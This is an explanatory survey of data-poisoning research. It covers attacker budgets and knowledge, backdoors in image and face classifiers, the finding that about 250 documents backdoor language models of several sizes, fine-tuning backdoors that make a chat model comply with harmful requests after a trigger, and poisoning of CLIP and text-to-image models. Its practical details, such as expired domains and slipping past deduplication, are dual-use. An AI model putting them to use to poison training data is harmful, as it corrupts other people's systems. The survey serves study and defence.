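# Data poisoning by attackers who control only training examples: budgets, knowledge and access

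## What can an attacker do by supplying only training data?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples. Anyone who supplies some of the examples therefore has some influence over the weights. A data-only attacker can supply or change training examples but controls nothing else in training or deployment.

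Data poisoning is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), dates the first such attacks to 2006, against programs that learned to recognise computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Security tools were natural early targets because they often learn from traffic that attackers send. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gave the field an early vocabulary. Data poisoning is a causative attack, which changes what a system learns through its training data, while an exploratory attack looks for mistakes that a finished system already makes.

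### From a web page to a model

Anyone with a forum account can post an answer to, for example, a question about home routers. An outsider has the most freedom when writing the post. Some weeks later, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, stores a copy. If the outsider then edits the post, the saved copy stays the same unless someone crawls the page again.

A company training a language model downloads the crawl and curates it. Text extraction strips out menus and advertisements, deduplication drops repeated passages, and filters remove what looks like spam or gibberish. The outsider has no access to these programs and can only write text that gets through them.

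If the post survives, it goes into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each next piece of text in a very large corpus. The outsider can do nothing at this stage. Post-training follows, with supervised fine-tuning on example prompts paired with desired answers and preference training on judgements of which of two answers is better. The forum post is not used in either, and the new training may weaken whatever the model learned from it. But a data-only attacker may also supply post-training data, as a hired annotator, a volunteer who contributes to public instruction datasets or a user who rates answers.

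Once the company deploys the model, the attacker is a user like any other. But some systems also learn from their users, so the attacker can supply training data again. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, mentions Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from the people who talked to it.

Image classifiers usually have a shorter training process. The developer collects labelled pictures from outside, then either trains a model from random weights or downloads a pretrained model and trains a final part on the new pictures. In both cases the developer runs the training, and an attacker can influence it only through the pictures they supply.

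### The attacker's problem has two levels

Write D for the clean training set and P for the poison set, the examples that the attacker contributes. The budget n caps the size of P. The loss L measures how badly a model with weights θ fits its training examples, and J is the attacker's score for the finished model. The attacker's problem is then:

> Choose P, with |P| ≤ n, to maximise J(θ(P)),
> where θ(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P).

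The first line describes the attacker, who aims to choose poisoned examples that make training produce a bad model. The second line describes the victim, who trains as usual on the clean and poisoned examples together. Cinà and colleagues call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside another. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) replaces the inner minimisation with the actual training procedure, including its starting weights and the order of the examples. This is closer to practice, where training rarely reaches a true minimum.

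The problem is hard because the attacker learns the score of a candidate poison set only by training a model on it. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, avoided this for support vector machines. A support vector machine separates two classes by the widest margin it can, and its solution shifts smoothly when one training point moves a little. The attacker can therefore calculate which way to move a poisoned point to raise the error most, take a small step, update the solution and repeat. Sosnin and colleagues find the best possible attack exactly by writing every training step into a single optimisation program, but they do this for small linear models with the random seed fixed.

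Nobody can compute the optimal poison for a large language model. An attacker can instead design poison using a surrogate, a model they train or download to stand in for a victim model they cannot see. Or they can skip the optimisation and insert a simple pattern into enough training examples for the model to learn it.

### Three things an attacker may want

The score J depends on the attacker's goal. For general damage, called an indiscriminate or availability attack, J is the error rate on ordinary inputs. Any developer who tests the model before release will notice the drop in accuracy if the attack succeeds. That may not bother the attacker. Barreno and colleagues imagined one who feeds an intrusion detector bad data until its administrators give up and switch it off.

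A targeted attack aims at one chosen input or a handful of them. J is high if the model gets those inputs wrong in the way the attacker wants, and the model should keep working on everything else. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a spammer who wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless messages built from the same words, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts single words cannot tell the two apart, so if it retrains on the harmless messages before the pitch arrives, it lets the pitch through. The spammer never modifies the filter directly and does not alter the pitch.

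A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, a string or a patch of pixels. Here J has two parts: the model should misbehave on inputs that contain the trigger and behave normally on the rest. The second part makes backdoors hard for a defender to detect, because ordinary testing measures behaviour on inputs without the trigger.

### A worked example

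Suppose a developer trains a classifier to sort pictures into ten classes, using 50,000 images, 5,000 per class. An attacker supplied 50 of these images, which are photographs of cats, ships and dogs. Each has a small yellow square in one corner and is labelled "truck". The poison count, the number of poisoned examples, is 50. The poison fraction, their share of the whole training set, is 0.1%, and they make up 1% of the truck class.

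During training, the model has to learn to label 50 pictures "truck" even though they look nothing like trucks. The only feature they share that the other 49,950 images lack is the yellow square. Treating the square as evidence for "truck" lowers the loss on the poisoned pictures without raising it on the clean ones.

The tester then needs two measurements. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended, in this case the share of non-truck images that come out as "truck" once the tester has pasted the square on them. With 10,000 test images, 1,000 of them trucks, the results might look like this (the figures are invented to show the arithmetic):

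| | Trained without poison | Trained with 50 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test images classified correctly, of 10,000 | 9,400 (94.0%) | 9,380 (93.8%) |
| Non-truck images with the square classified as "truck", of 9,000 | 45 (0.5%) | 8,550 (95.0%) |

The second row has to exclude real trucks, because otherwise a completely failed attack would still score about 10% when the model correctly recognised them. The column for the unpoisoned model also matters, because a large enough patch can confuse even an unpoisoned classifier.

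Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested such attacks on face recognition with a dataset of around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In the simplest attack, they took a photograph of one person, made five copies with slight random noise, labelled them with another person's name and added them to the training set. In all ten repetitions, the trained model identified the original photograph and every new noisy copy of it as the second person. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

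Five images sufficed because the attack covered variations of a single photograph. Chen and colleagues also tested a trigger that anybody could wear, editing a pair of glasses onto other people's faces. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of about 90%. When they faded the glasses to 20% strength in the training images, to hide them from human eyes, 57 images still gave a success rate above 90% for the purple pair, but only 7.25% for a large black-framed pair. With 577 images, the rate was above 90% for every pair they tried. The often-repeated figure of "around 50" samples therefore depends on choosing an effective trigger.

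The 600,000 figure also makes the attack look somewhat more impressive than it was. It counts the whole dataset, but Chen and colleagues set some images aside for testing and for making poison, and each training pass used 115,470 images. More importantly, the poison was fairly concentrated in the class it had to affect, though scarce in the dataset as a whole. The dataset averaged fewer than 470 images per person, so for a target with the average number, 57 poisoned portraits would make up more than a tenth of the images under that name.

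### What limits the attacker

Budget, knowledge, label control and access limit what a data-only attacker can do. Published attacks differ so much in these limits that their success rates mean little unless the limits are reported too.

An attacker's budget is the amount of poisoned data they can place, measured as a count or as a fraction of the training set. Early theory used fractions. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Kearns and Li that an attacker who controls at least ε/(1 + ε) of the examples can in general prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of ε. For a target error of 5%, that is about 4.8% of the data. The theorem concerns general damage, and a backdoor that leaves ordinary error unchanged can require far less poison. What counts as a small budget has changed accordingly. Cinà and colleagues count anything up to 10% of the training set as small, which would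 be an enormous amount of text in a web crawl, while language-model experiments have since produced a backdoor with about 250 documents.

A white-box attacker knows the model, the training method and the data in full, a gray-box attacker knows part of this, and a black-box attacker knows none of it. Biggio and colleagues studied a white-box attacker who knew the learning algorithm and all 100 training images (handwritten digits from two classes) and added a single crafted image. In the runs they show, the error rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. They admitted that such knowledge is generally unrealistic and presented the result as a worst case. Chen and colleagues instead assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor any of the clean training data.

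Chen's attacker could also write labels into the training set, since every poisoned face carried a false name. Chen and colleagues had in mind an insider on the data collection team. This is a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example carries a label or answer that a human checker would accept, so the attacker has to hide the influence in the example itself. Barreno and colleagues had already pointed out in 2010 that careful hand-labelling takes the choice of label away from the attacker. This limit nearly disappears in language model pretraining, where there is no separate label. The model learns to predict the document itself, and the document's author wrote all of it.

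Access means which data sources the attacker can reach, and when. If a company trains a model once on a fixed, old dataset, an outsider can poison it only if they added examples before the dataset was finalized. Systems that keep learning are more exposed. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) singles out classifiers whose operators retrain them on data collected during use, especially where nobody checks the labels.

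### Adding examples and altering them

Most outside attackers can only add training examples, not change or remove existing ones. Biggio and colleagues gave this as one reason to take poisoning seriously, because an attacker who usually cannot get into an existing training database may well be able to contribute new data, for instance by submitting malware to a repository that collects samples. Attackers can put whatever they like in the examples they add, but they still have to get each one noticed and accepted, and the clean data dilutes its effect.

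Altering existing examples is harder to arrange than adding new ones, but each altered example has a stronger effect. Each one replaces a clean example, so the dataset stays at N examples instead of growing to N + n. It also takes the place of something that somebody has already approved, perhaps with a correct label attached. Someone who gains control of a web address that a dataset already lists can alter examples in this way. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish an attacker who may change up to n examples by a bounded amount, such as a slight shift in pixel values, from one who may replace n examples outright. The bound represents scrutiny, since the attacker has to stay close to the original if people or programs will compare the altered example with what it ought to look like.

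### What the trainer has and the data-only attacker lacks

NIST lists model control and source-code control as capabilities separate from control of training data. A person who trains the model can change the loss to reward the backdoor directly, repeat the poisoned examples as often as needed, test the result and start again if it fails, or edit the weights. A person who writes the training code, or a library it depends on, can tamper with something as obscure as the random number generator. An attacker who controls only training data can do none of this. They may not know when the model will be trained or with what settings, and they cannot check whether the poisoning worked or control what the developer trains the model on afterwards.

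Accounts of the field often fail to distinguish attackers who supply only training data from those who control the training process. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, credits BadNets, the best-known early backdoor attack on image classifiers, with showing that a small number of poisoned samples can implant a backdoor. Cinà and colleagues list the same attack under outsourced training, where a dishonest contractor runs the whole training process and returns a finished model. The contractor may have implanted the backdoor using only poisoned data, but could also see the dataset, choose what fraction to poison and check that the attack worked.

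NIST notes that backdoor attacks, unlike other poisoning attacks, require control of some test inputs as well as training data, because the trigger has to appear in those inputs. With a public chatbot, the attacker can type the trigger themselves. To affect other people's conversations, they need a trigger that those people will type anyway, or one that appears in text the system reads on their behalf.

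## How many poisoned examples does a language-model backdoor need as training grows?

Researchers who poisoned the pretraining data of language models used to give the attacker a fixed percentage of it. A percentage seems the natural unit because each training step fits the weights to a whole batch of examples, so more clean data should weaken the effect of the same amount of poison. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, poisoned 0.1% of the data in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, but they trained models of every size on the same amount of text. With the dataset size fixed, the percentage and the number of poisoned documents rise and fall together, so nobody can tell which of them matters.

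Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed percentage matters a great deal for large models. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule, known as Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 model, is to train on about 20 tokens for every parameter, or weight, in the model. A model with 13 billion parameters then needs 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed to supply 0.1% of them would have to write 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the attacker would have to write nearly 6 million documents. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, large models would be fairly safe from anyone who could not publish on that scale.

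### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the dataset. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, for a total of eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. They used three random seeds per setting and trained 72 models in all.

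The backdoor makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document opens with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, says they chose this crude behaviour because it has a clear measure of success and shows up in a model straight after pretraining. Researchers can reliably measure a backdoor for insecure code only after training the model further on writing code.

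To test the backdoor, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote. For a text of N tokens:

> perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random text has a very high perplexity because its tokens are unpredictable. Souly and colleagues measured how much perplexity rose when they added the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because a rise that large makes the text noticeably worse.

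The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, where the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. In Anthropic's plots of the Chinchilla-optimal runs with 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model ends at a rise of about 240 and the three larger models at roughly 400 to 520. If clean data diluted the poison, the smallest model should show the largest rise, because poison made up the largest share of its training data. With 500 documents, all four models end between about 355 and 460.

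The timing fits too. In nearly every run, perplexity after the trigger starts to rise once the model has seen between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. The rise starts about twice as early with 500 poisoned documents in the training data as with 250, and it never starts with 100. Souly and colleagues tested no counts between 100 and 250, so the minimum for this backdoor could be well below 250.

### Converting a count into a share

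The percentages given with this result are the poisoned share of the corpus's tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, which is divided by the total number of tokens in the corpus.

| Model | Training tokens | Token share of 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents needed for 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
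| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The shortest run, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens, had a poison fraction of 0.007%. The fraction therefore varied about 43-fold across the study, while the same number of poisoned documents worked throughout.

A share of documents is a different quantity from a share of tokens, and accounts of poisoning sometimes mix them up. To get from one to the other:

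> document share ≈ token share × (average length of a clean document ÷ average length of a poisoned one)

If clean documents averaged 1,000 tokens (a round number for illustration), the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus would hold 260 million documents. The 250 poisoned documents would be about 0.0001% of all documents and 0.00016% of all tokens. These figures count documents that survive crawling and filtering, so an attacker would have to publish more than 250 pages.

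### Model size and dataset size grew together

The number of poisoned examples needed may stay nearly constant because clean data hardly dilutes a backdoor, or because larger models make up for some dilution by learning more from each poisoned example. There is evidence that larger models do learn more from poisoned examples. Bowen and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors that make a model run an attacker's command also strengthen with model size when the training data stays the same. Souly and colleagues think that greater susceptibility may be offsetting a small amount of dilution in their results.

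The best way to test whether clean data dilutes the poison is to vary the amount of clean data while holding the model's size fixed. Souly and colleagues did this in pretraining runs for their two smaller models, using from half to twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents each time. This suggests that dilution is weak, but the test covered only a fourfold range, whereas the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus is about 22 times the size of the 600-million-parameter model's. Developers often train small models on far more than the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. This enlarges the dataset without enlarging the model, so the attacker doesn't benefit from any extra susceptibility that comes with model size.

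### Spacing and order

Souly and colleagues ran a second set of pretraining experiments on Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its original run and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. This changes the output less drastically than gibberish does, since the model still has to write sensible text. They varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

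The model did need more poisoned examples to learn the switch when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, and in the batches with poison, 10%, 25% or 50% of them were poisoned. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. About 1,000 poisoned examples provide ten updates when the share is 10%, but only two when it is 50%.

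An attacker on the open web is unlikely to run into this problem. The 13-billion-parameter run had about one poisoned document per billion tokens, which is far more text than a batch contains, so almost every poisoned document fell in a separate update. The problem may matter more for an attacker who relies on a single page. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make the page bigger, but if most of that page ended up in the same batch, it might teach the model less than the same text spread over 250 pages. The poisoned documents in the main experiment were all built to one pattern, so the results do not separate the effect of the number of documents from that of the number of poisoned tokens.

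Clean data weakens a backdoor more when it comes after the poison than when it is mixed in with it. Once the German backdoor worked nearly every time, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and saw no clear pattern. In another run, they put five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training. The success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same amount.

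Clean training also helped the attacker. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after strings that only resembled the trigger, which might have revealed the backdoor. Clean training quickly stopped this, well before the response to the real trigger had faded.

### From 1,000 to 100,000 fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can vary the amount of clean data much more widely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. The attack success rate hardly changed when they added ordinary instructions to increase the total dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They obtained similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make that model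 answer in German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

They also searched for simple formulas that fitted these results. For Llama, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the best fit was:

> attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

For a fixed success rate, the required β then grows roughly as log log n. Under this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The formula fitted for Pythia did not contain n. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas would fit their data about equally well, so extrapolating the log log n growth to a trillion examples would be a mistake.

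The number also depends on the developer's training choices. One is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. With 1,000 examples in the dataset, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. The order of the data also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. When they put it at the end, 100 or more poisoned examples worked well at a constant learning rate, but not under a schedule that lowers the learning rate towards the end of training. A data-only attacker knows none of these settings, so it makes sense for them to supply several times the minimum.

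### When clean data makes the backdoor stronger

In all of these experiments, clean data either made little difference or weakened the backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which the attack needs clean data. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer everything in German, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contain no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. Earlier work on "subliminal learning" had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from such data if both start from the same weights.

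The fresh copy never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues also mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, but never when it mentioned other names. Longer training does not explain this, because the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still gave 0% German answers after as many training steps as the largest mixture took. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones gave at most 4%.

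Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. When every training example is a number list from Michael, the model cannot tell whether the German trait belongs to number lists or to Michael, and it settles on number lists because that takes a smaller change to the weights. Ordinary conversation contains no number lists, so nobody sees any German. Clean lists from other people rule this explanation out and leave Michael as the only feature that predicts the trait. If n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones, the share of the trait that appears after the trigger is:

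> L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The number q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76. Adding any amount of unrelated data leaves L at 0.03, because q is 0. This agrees with the experiment, where replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data brought the German answers back to 0%.

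The effect also appears without a teacher model. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. With 500 such images, the classifier labelled only 9.8% of patched digits outside that range as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. The patch nearly always worked on the digits 0 to 4 with or without the clean images, so the clean data was needed only to spread the backdoor to inputs unlike the poisoned ones. The number lists also require this kind of spread, since the trait has to carry over from lists to conversation. An attacker may gain little from the effect if their poisoned documents already show exactly the behaviour they want, as the gibberish documents do.

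Clarke and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of poisoned lists that works. With 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128 examples, 400 poisoned lists gave 0%, 500 gave 18% by the end of training and 1,500 gave 70%. There is no sharp minimum, since in two more sets of runs with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, most runs never produced any German.

The minimum appears to depend on the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists, batches of 16, 32 or 64 gave 0% in every run, while two of the three runs with batches of 256 reached 24%. The backdoor began to appear at a batch size of about 200, where each batch contains one poisoned list on average. When more clean data was added to 500 poisoned lists, the German answers nearly disappeared. So in this experiment clean data first helped the backdoor and later diluted the poison, which the regression formula does not predict.

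But a backdoor does not always need one poisoned example per batch. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor survived at an average of 0.48 poisoned lists per batch, and in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs nearly every batch contained no poison. A list of numbers carries only a faint trace of German, while a gibberish document is a direct example of the output the attacker wants. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. They fine-tuned two fairly small language models, mostly by training a small set of added weights. Their results matter most to a developer who tests suspicious data by training on it alone, because poison that looks harmless in that test may become active in the full mixture.

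### General damage does get diluted

Clean text does not contain the trigger, so training on it does not push a model to unlearn a backdoor. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything lacks this advantage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied this kind of damage by corrupting a fraction ε of the training tokens and measuring the relative increase Δ in perplexity on clean text, compared with a matching clean model. Over the range they tested, Δ was roughly C × ε^a, where C is a constant and the exponent a is generally not a whole number.

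That was a surprise, because smooth models predict an exponent of exactly 2. A model with a single weight θ shows why. Suppose the clean loss is θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and the poisoned examples pull towards 1 with a loss of (θ − 1)²/2. Training on the mixture minimises:

> (1 − ε) × θ²/2 + ε × (θ − 1)²/2

The minimum is at θ = ε, so the weight moves in proportion to the poison. But the clean loss at that point is only ε²/2, because the clean loss curve is flat at the bottom. Doubling the poison therefore quadruples the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for models with many weights, provided the loss is smooth and the clean model is at a proper minimum.

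Real training runs break these conditions. Halder and colleagues point to data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A learner has to set a limit, τ, on how much any one example can influence it. Lowering τ discards useful information, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−β), while raising τ increases the effect of the poison, which is proportional to ε × τ^γ. The best τ balances the two, and the damage then grows as ε^(2β/(β+γ)). The exponent is 1 if β and γ are equal, and it approaches 2 only as β becomes very large, when extreme examples no longer carry much information.

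They argue that in a language model, the length of training acts as the limit. Training learns some directions in weight space quickly and others very slowly, so a run that stops after a finite time leaves some of both the clean signal and the poison unlearned. This fits their observation that the exponent changes during training and with model size. The link to real language models still rests on assumptions that they describe as open, and they used higher poison fractions than backdoor studies do.

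Part of the theory also suggests why backdoors behave differently, although Halder and colleagues did not model triggers. In their solvable regression problem, the exponent depends on the amount of clean data for each feature. Poison contributes little to what the model learns about a feature with many clean examples, but when each feature has only a few, a single poisoned example can dominate the features it touches. A rare trigger is an extreme case because it has no clean examples.

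The general damage from a fixed number of poisoned documents therefore shrinks as the corpus grows. Going from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens cuts the poison fraction about 22-fold. If the constant C stays the same, the damage also falls about 22-fold with an exponent of 1, and about 470-fold with an exponent of 2. C rose with model size in their runs, so the real decline would be smaller. The 250-document result is no reason to expect that a few hundred bad pages could make a large model worse in general.

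### How far "near-constant" reaches

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as training sets grow, because attackers have more places to plant poison while the amount they need stays about the same. This goes further than their experiments. The largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, and one of 10 trillion would be about 38 times larger. Every comparison across model sizes also used Chinchilla-optimal amounts of data, so the results provide little evidence about small models trained for much longer.

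The behaviours that Souly and colleagues tested in pretraining were also simple, only gibberish and the switch to German. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern will hold for larger models, or for backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety guardrails. Earlier work found those backdoors harder to achieve than gibberish. The Llama experiment showed the same pattern with a backdoor against safety training, but the attacker poisoned the fine-tuning data directly.

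The number of poisoned examples needed also varies by model. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more than Llama before it complied with harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues could not determine why because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. In Clarke and colleagues' number-list experiment, Qwen3-8B learned the backdoor from about 500 poisoned lists. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model from Google, answered in German in fewer than 5% of cases after training on 1,500 poisoned lists and in 43% after training on 3,000.

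## Why do image-text models need so few poisoned examples?

An image-text model learns from pictures on web pages and their captions, which nobody checks by hand. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on about 400 million pairs. People use CLIP to classify and search for images, to filter other datasets and as part of larger systems. Researchers have implanted backdoors in image-text models by poisoning one training pair in ten thousand.

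### How contrastive training works

CLIP has two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every caption. Write s_ij for the similarity between image i and caption j, so that s_ii belongs to a true pair. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, give a loss that amounts to:

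> L = −(1/2N) × Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ) + log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji/τ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability p that the model assigns to the right caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption i. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities. Lowering the loss makes matching pairs more similar and mismatched pairs less similar.

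The derivative of the first term shows that the pull on a pair is proportional to 1 − p, so a pair that the model already matches well has little effect on the weights. A picture of a ship with the caption "a photo of a banana" has p close to 0, so it gets nearly the full pull until the model has learned it.

The finished model has no fixed list of classes. To sort pictures of cats and dogs, a user embeds the prompts "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and assigns each picture to the prompt with the closest embedding. This is called zero-shot classification. An attacker can exploit it by moving a picture's embedding towards the wrong prompt.

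### Three images in three million

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million captioned web images. In their simplest attack, they chose one picture and a wrong class for it, such as "basketball", and added copies of the picture with captions containing the class name. Three poisoned pairs, 0.0001% of the dataset, made the model choose that class out of 1,000 for the picture 40% of the time.

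The attacker has to pair the same picture with many different captions. Training can match a poisoned pair by moving the picture's embedding towards the caption's or the caption's embedding towards the picture's, and only the first helps the attacker. Varying the captions favours the first, because moving one picture's embedding is easier than moving the embeddings of all the captions.

To plant a backdoor, the researchers pasted a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image area, onto many different pictures and gave those pictures captions from the target class. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time. Huang and colleagues later reached 100% with the same poison fraction, which was about 230 images because they could download only 2.3 million of the pairs. They always used "banana" as the target and wrote captions from templates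 like those the classifier uses as prompts, which may have made the attack easier. With a vision transformer, a different type of image encoder, they poisoned 0.1% of the pairs.

Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the dataset and measured how similar the embeddings of patched pictures became. The effect of 300 poisoned pairs hardly changed between 50,000 and 3 million training examples, but 75 pairs worked less well once the dataset passed a million. The result for 300 pairs resembles Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. However, the attack on a single picture got harder with more data, and on a dataset of 15 million images, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded only 20% of the time.

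These counts are not directly comparable with the 250 documents in the language-model experiments. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 passes through the data, so three poisoned pairs appeared a combined 90 times during training.

### The attacker writes the caption too

Carlini and Terzis contrast their 0.01% poisoning rate with the roughly 1% that earlier backdoor attacks on image models needed. But the earlier figure is for clean-label attacks, in which poisoned images keep correct labels. On the web, whoever publishes a picture also writes its caption, often as alternative text that browsers show only if the image fails to load. An attacker can also take over a picture that a dataset already lists, for example by buying an expired domain. Dataset builders filter out duplicates and captions that fit their images badly, but they designed these filters to reduce noise, and Carlini and Terzis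 argue that small changes to the image or wording get past duplicate removal.

The face-recognition experiments by Chen and colleagues are a fairer comparison, because the attacker chose the labels there too. Their 57 pictures with sunglasses were about 0.05% of the images in each training pass, only five times the fraction that Carlini and Terzis used. The face-recognition backdoor took fewer images in total. Much of the apparent weakness of image-text models therefore comes from the attacker's control over captions and from measuring the poison as a fraction of a large dataset.

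Most of that dataset is unrelated to the attack. Carlini and Terzis targeted a picture from outside the training set, so no clean pair gave it a correct caption. Other pictures of similar things weaken the attack somewhat, but millions of captions about unrelated subjects barely affect it.

### Counting poison against one concept

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks on text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written prompt. The attacker wants a model to draw, for example, a cat whenever somebody asks for a dog. There is no trigger, so the poison has to compete with every clean picture of a dog. The paper argues that a small number of poisoned examples can still be enough, because even common concepts are a small part of a large dataset. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pairs, the word "dragon" appears in 0.049% of captions, and more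 than 92% of nouns appear in fewer than 0.04%.

The researchers tested this by training a model from scratch on a million image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions. An average of 2,260 clean pairs related to each attacked concept. The table shows the poisoned examples as a share of the whole dataset and as a share of the examples of the attacked concept. A separate image classifier judged whether the generated pictures showed the wrong thing.

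| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Share of the whole dataset | Share of the concept's examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled pictures | 500 | 0.05% | 18% | 77% |
| Mislabelled pictures | 1,000 | 0.1% | 31% | 92% |
| Nightshade | 200 | 0.02% | 8% | 96% |

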